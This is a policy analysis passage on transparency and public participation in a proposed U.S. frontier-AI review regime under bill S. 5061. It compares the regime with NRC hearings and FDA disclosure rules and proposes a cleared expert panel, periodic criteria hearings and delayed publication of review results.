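Warner's S. 5061 sets looser rules for its AI Risk Board. The board would have to announce its meetings and keep minutes, but the Commerce Secretary could close a session on any of five grounds: classified information, sensitive cybersecurity weaknesses, threat information, proprietary business information, or anything else exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information law. The last ground is very broad, because the exemptions cover much of the advice officials give each other before a decision. Federal law normally requires written reasons for closing an advisory meeting, but S. 5061 overrides that section and does not restate the requirement.

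The bill would also create a registry of publicly available frontier models, but it does not specify whether the public could read the registry.

### Why a public hearing hardly fits into 30 days

Suppose the reviewer gets Heron on Saturday 6 February 2027 and must decide by 8 March. If the reviewer published a notice on Monday 8 February and followed the NRC's 30-day rule, the hearing could not take place until 10 March.

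Federal advisory committees normally need to give only 15 days' notice, which would allow a meeting on 23 February. By then, under the testing schedule used earlier, the reviewer would have finished its automated tests but not the expert probing or the long agent tasks. If the public then had two weeks to comment in writing, as at the NRC, the last comments would arrive on 9 March, a day after the decision.

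A later meeting would not solve the problem. A reactor's neighbours know the roads and rivers around it, but nobody outside Alder and its chosen testers would have used Heron. The reviewer would also be unable to discuss the most important results in public.

### Three substitutes

The government could set up a standing expert panel by clearing about a dozen specialists in advance and asking a few of them to examine each full review. If the panel took the same share of the review time as the NRC's committee, it would need one to three days of a 30-day review. The members would see the secret results and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supported the decision. The panel should choose which reviews to skip, as Bowen and colleagues recommend for the NRC's committee. Its opinion would protect Heron's review from pressure only if the deciding official could not replace the members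 at will.

The reviewer could hold a public hearing once or twice a year on which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept. Small developers, hospitals and civil-liberties groups could take part without seeing an unreleased model, and the reviewer would have months to consider their evidence. The resulting criteria would apply to every model until the next hearing.

Settling general questions once is not enough to make later reviews quick. The American Nuclear Society's *A ‘fresh look’ at the mandatory hearing* notes that two proposed reactors at Turkey Point in Florida used a design the NRC had already certified. The project was the fifth of its kind to get a licence, yet its review took 89,000 staff hours. An AI law would have to stop the reviewer and objectors from reopening settled criteria in each case, unless a model showed a danger not covered at the hearing.

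**Delayed publication.** When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must normally publish a summary of its review within 48 hours and the main documents within 30 days. A similar rule would require a summary for Heron by 10 March and a fuller report by 7 April. The reviewer could hold back an unrepaired weakness for longer, but should have to renew the delay every 90 days and tell Congress why. If Alder had released Heron's weights, some weaknesses might never be safe to publish.

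### Does security require secrecy?

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. If they published a finding that Heron can break into hospital networks, thieves would learn that its weights are worth stealing. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass the test. In biology, an attacker could learn even from a detailed criterion which step in making a weapon is hardest.

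None of this justifies hiding the whole process. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by groups as different as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, accepts that the government may have to withhold some portions of the framework but asks it to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. For example, the reviewer could publish a rule that a model needs repairs if it can take over a simulated company network without human help in more than a set share of attempts, while keeping the network's design secret.

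This works better for hacking than for biology, where the public rule might have to name only a broad category of weapon and leave the details to a classified annex. In both cases, outsiders would have to trust that the secret tests measured what the public rule described. The standing panel could check this before the first model arrived for review, when no launch date would depend on the result.
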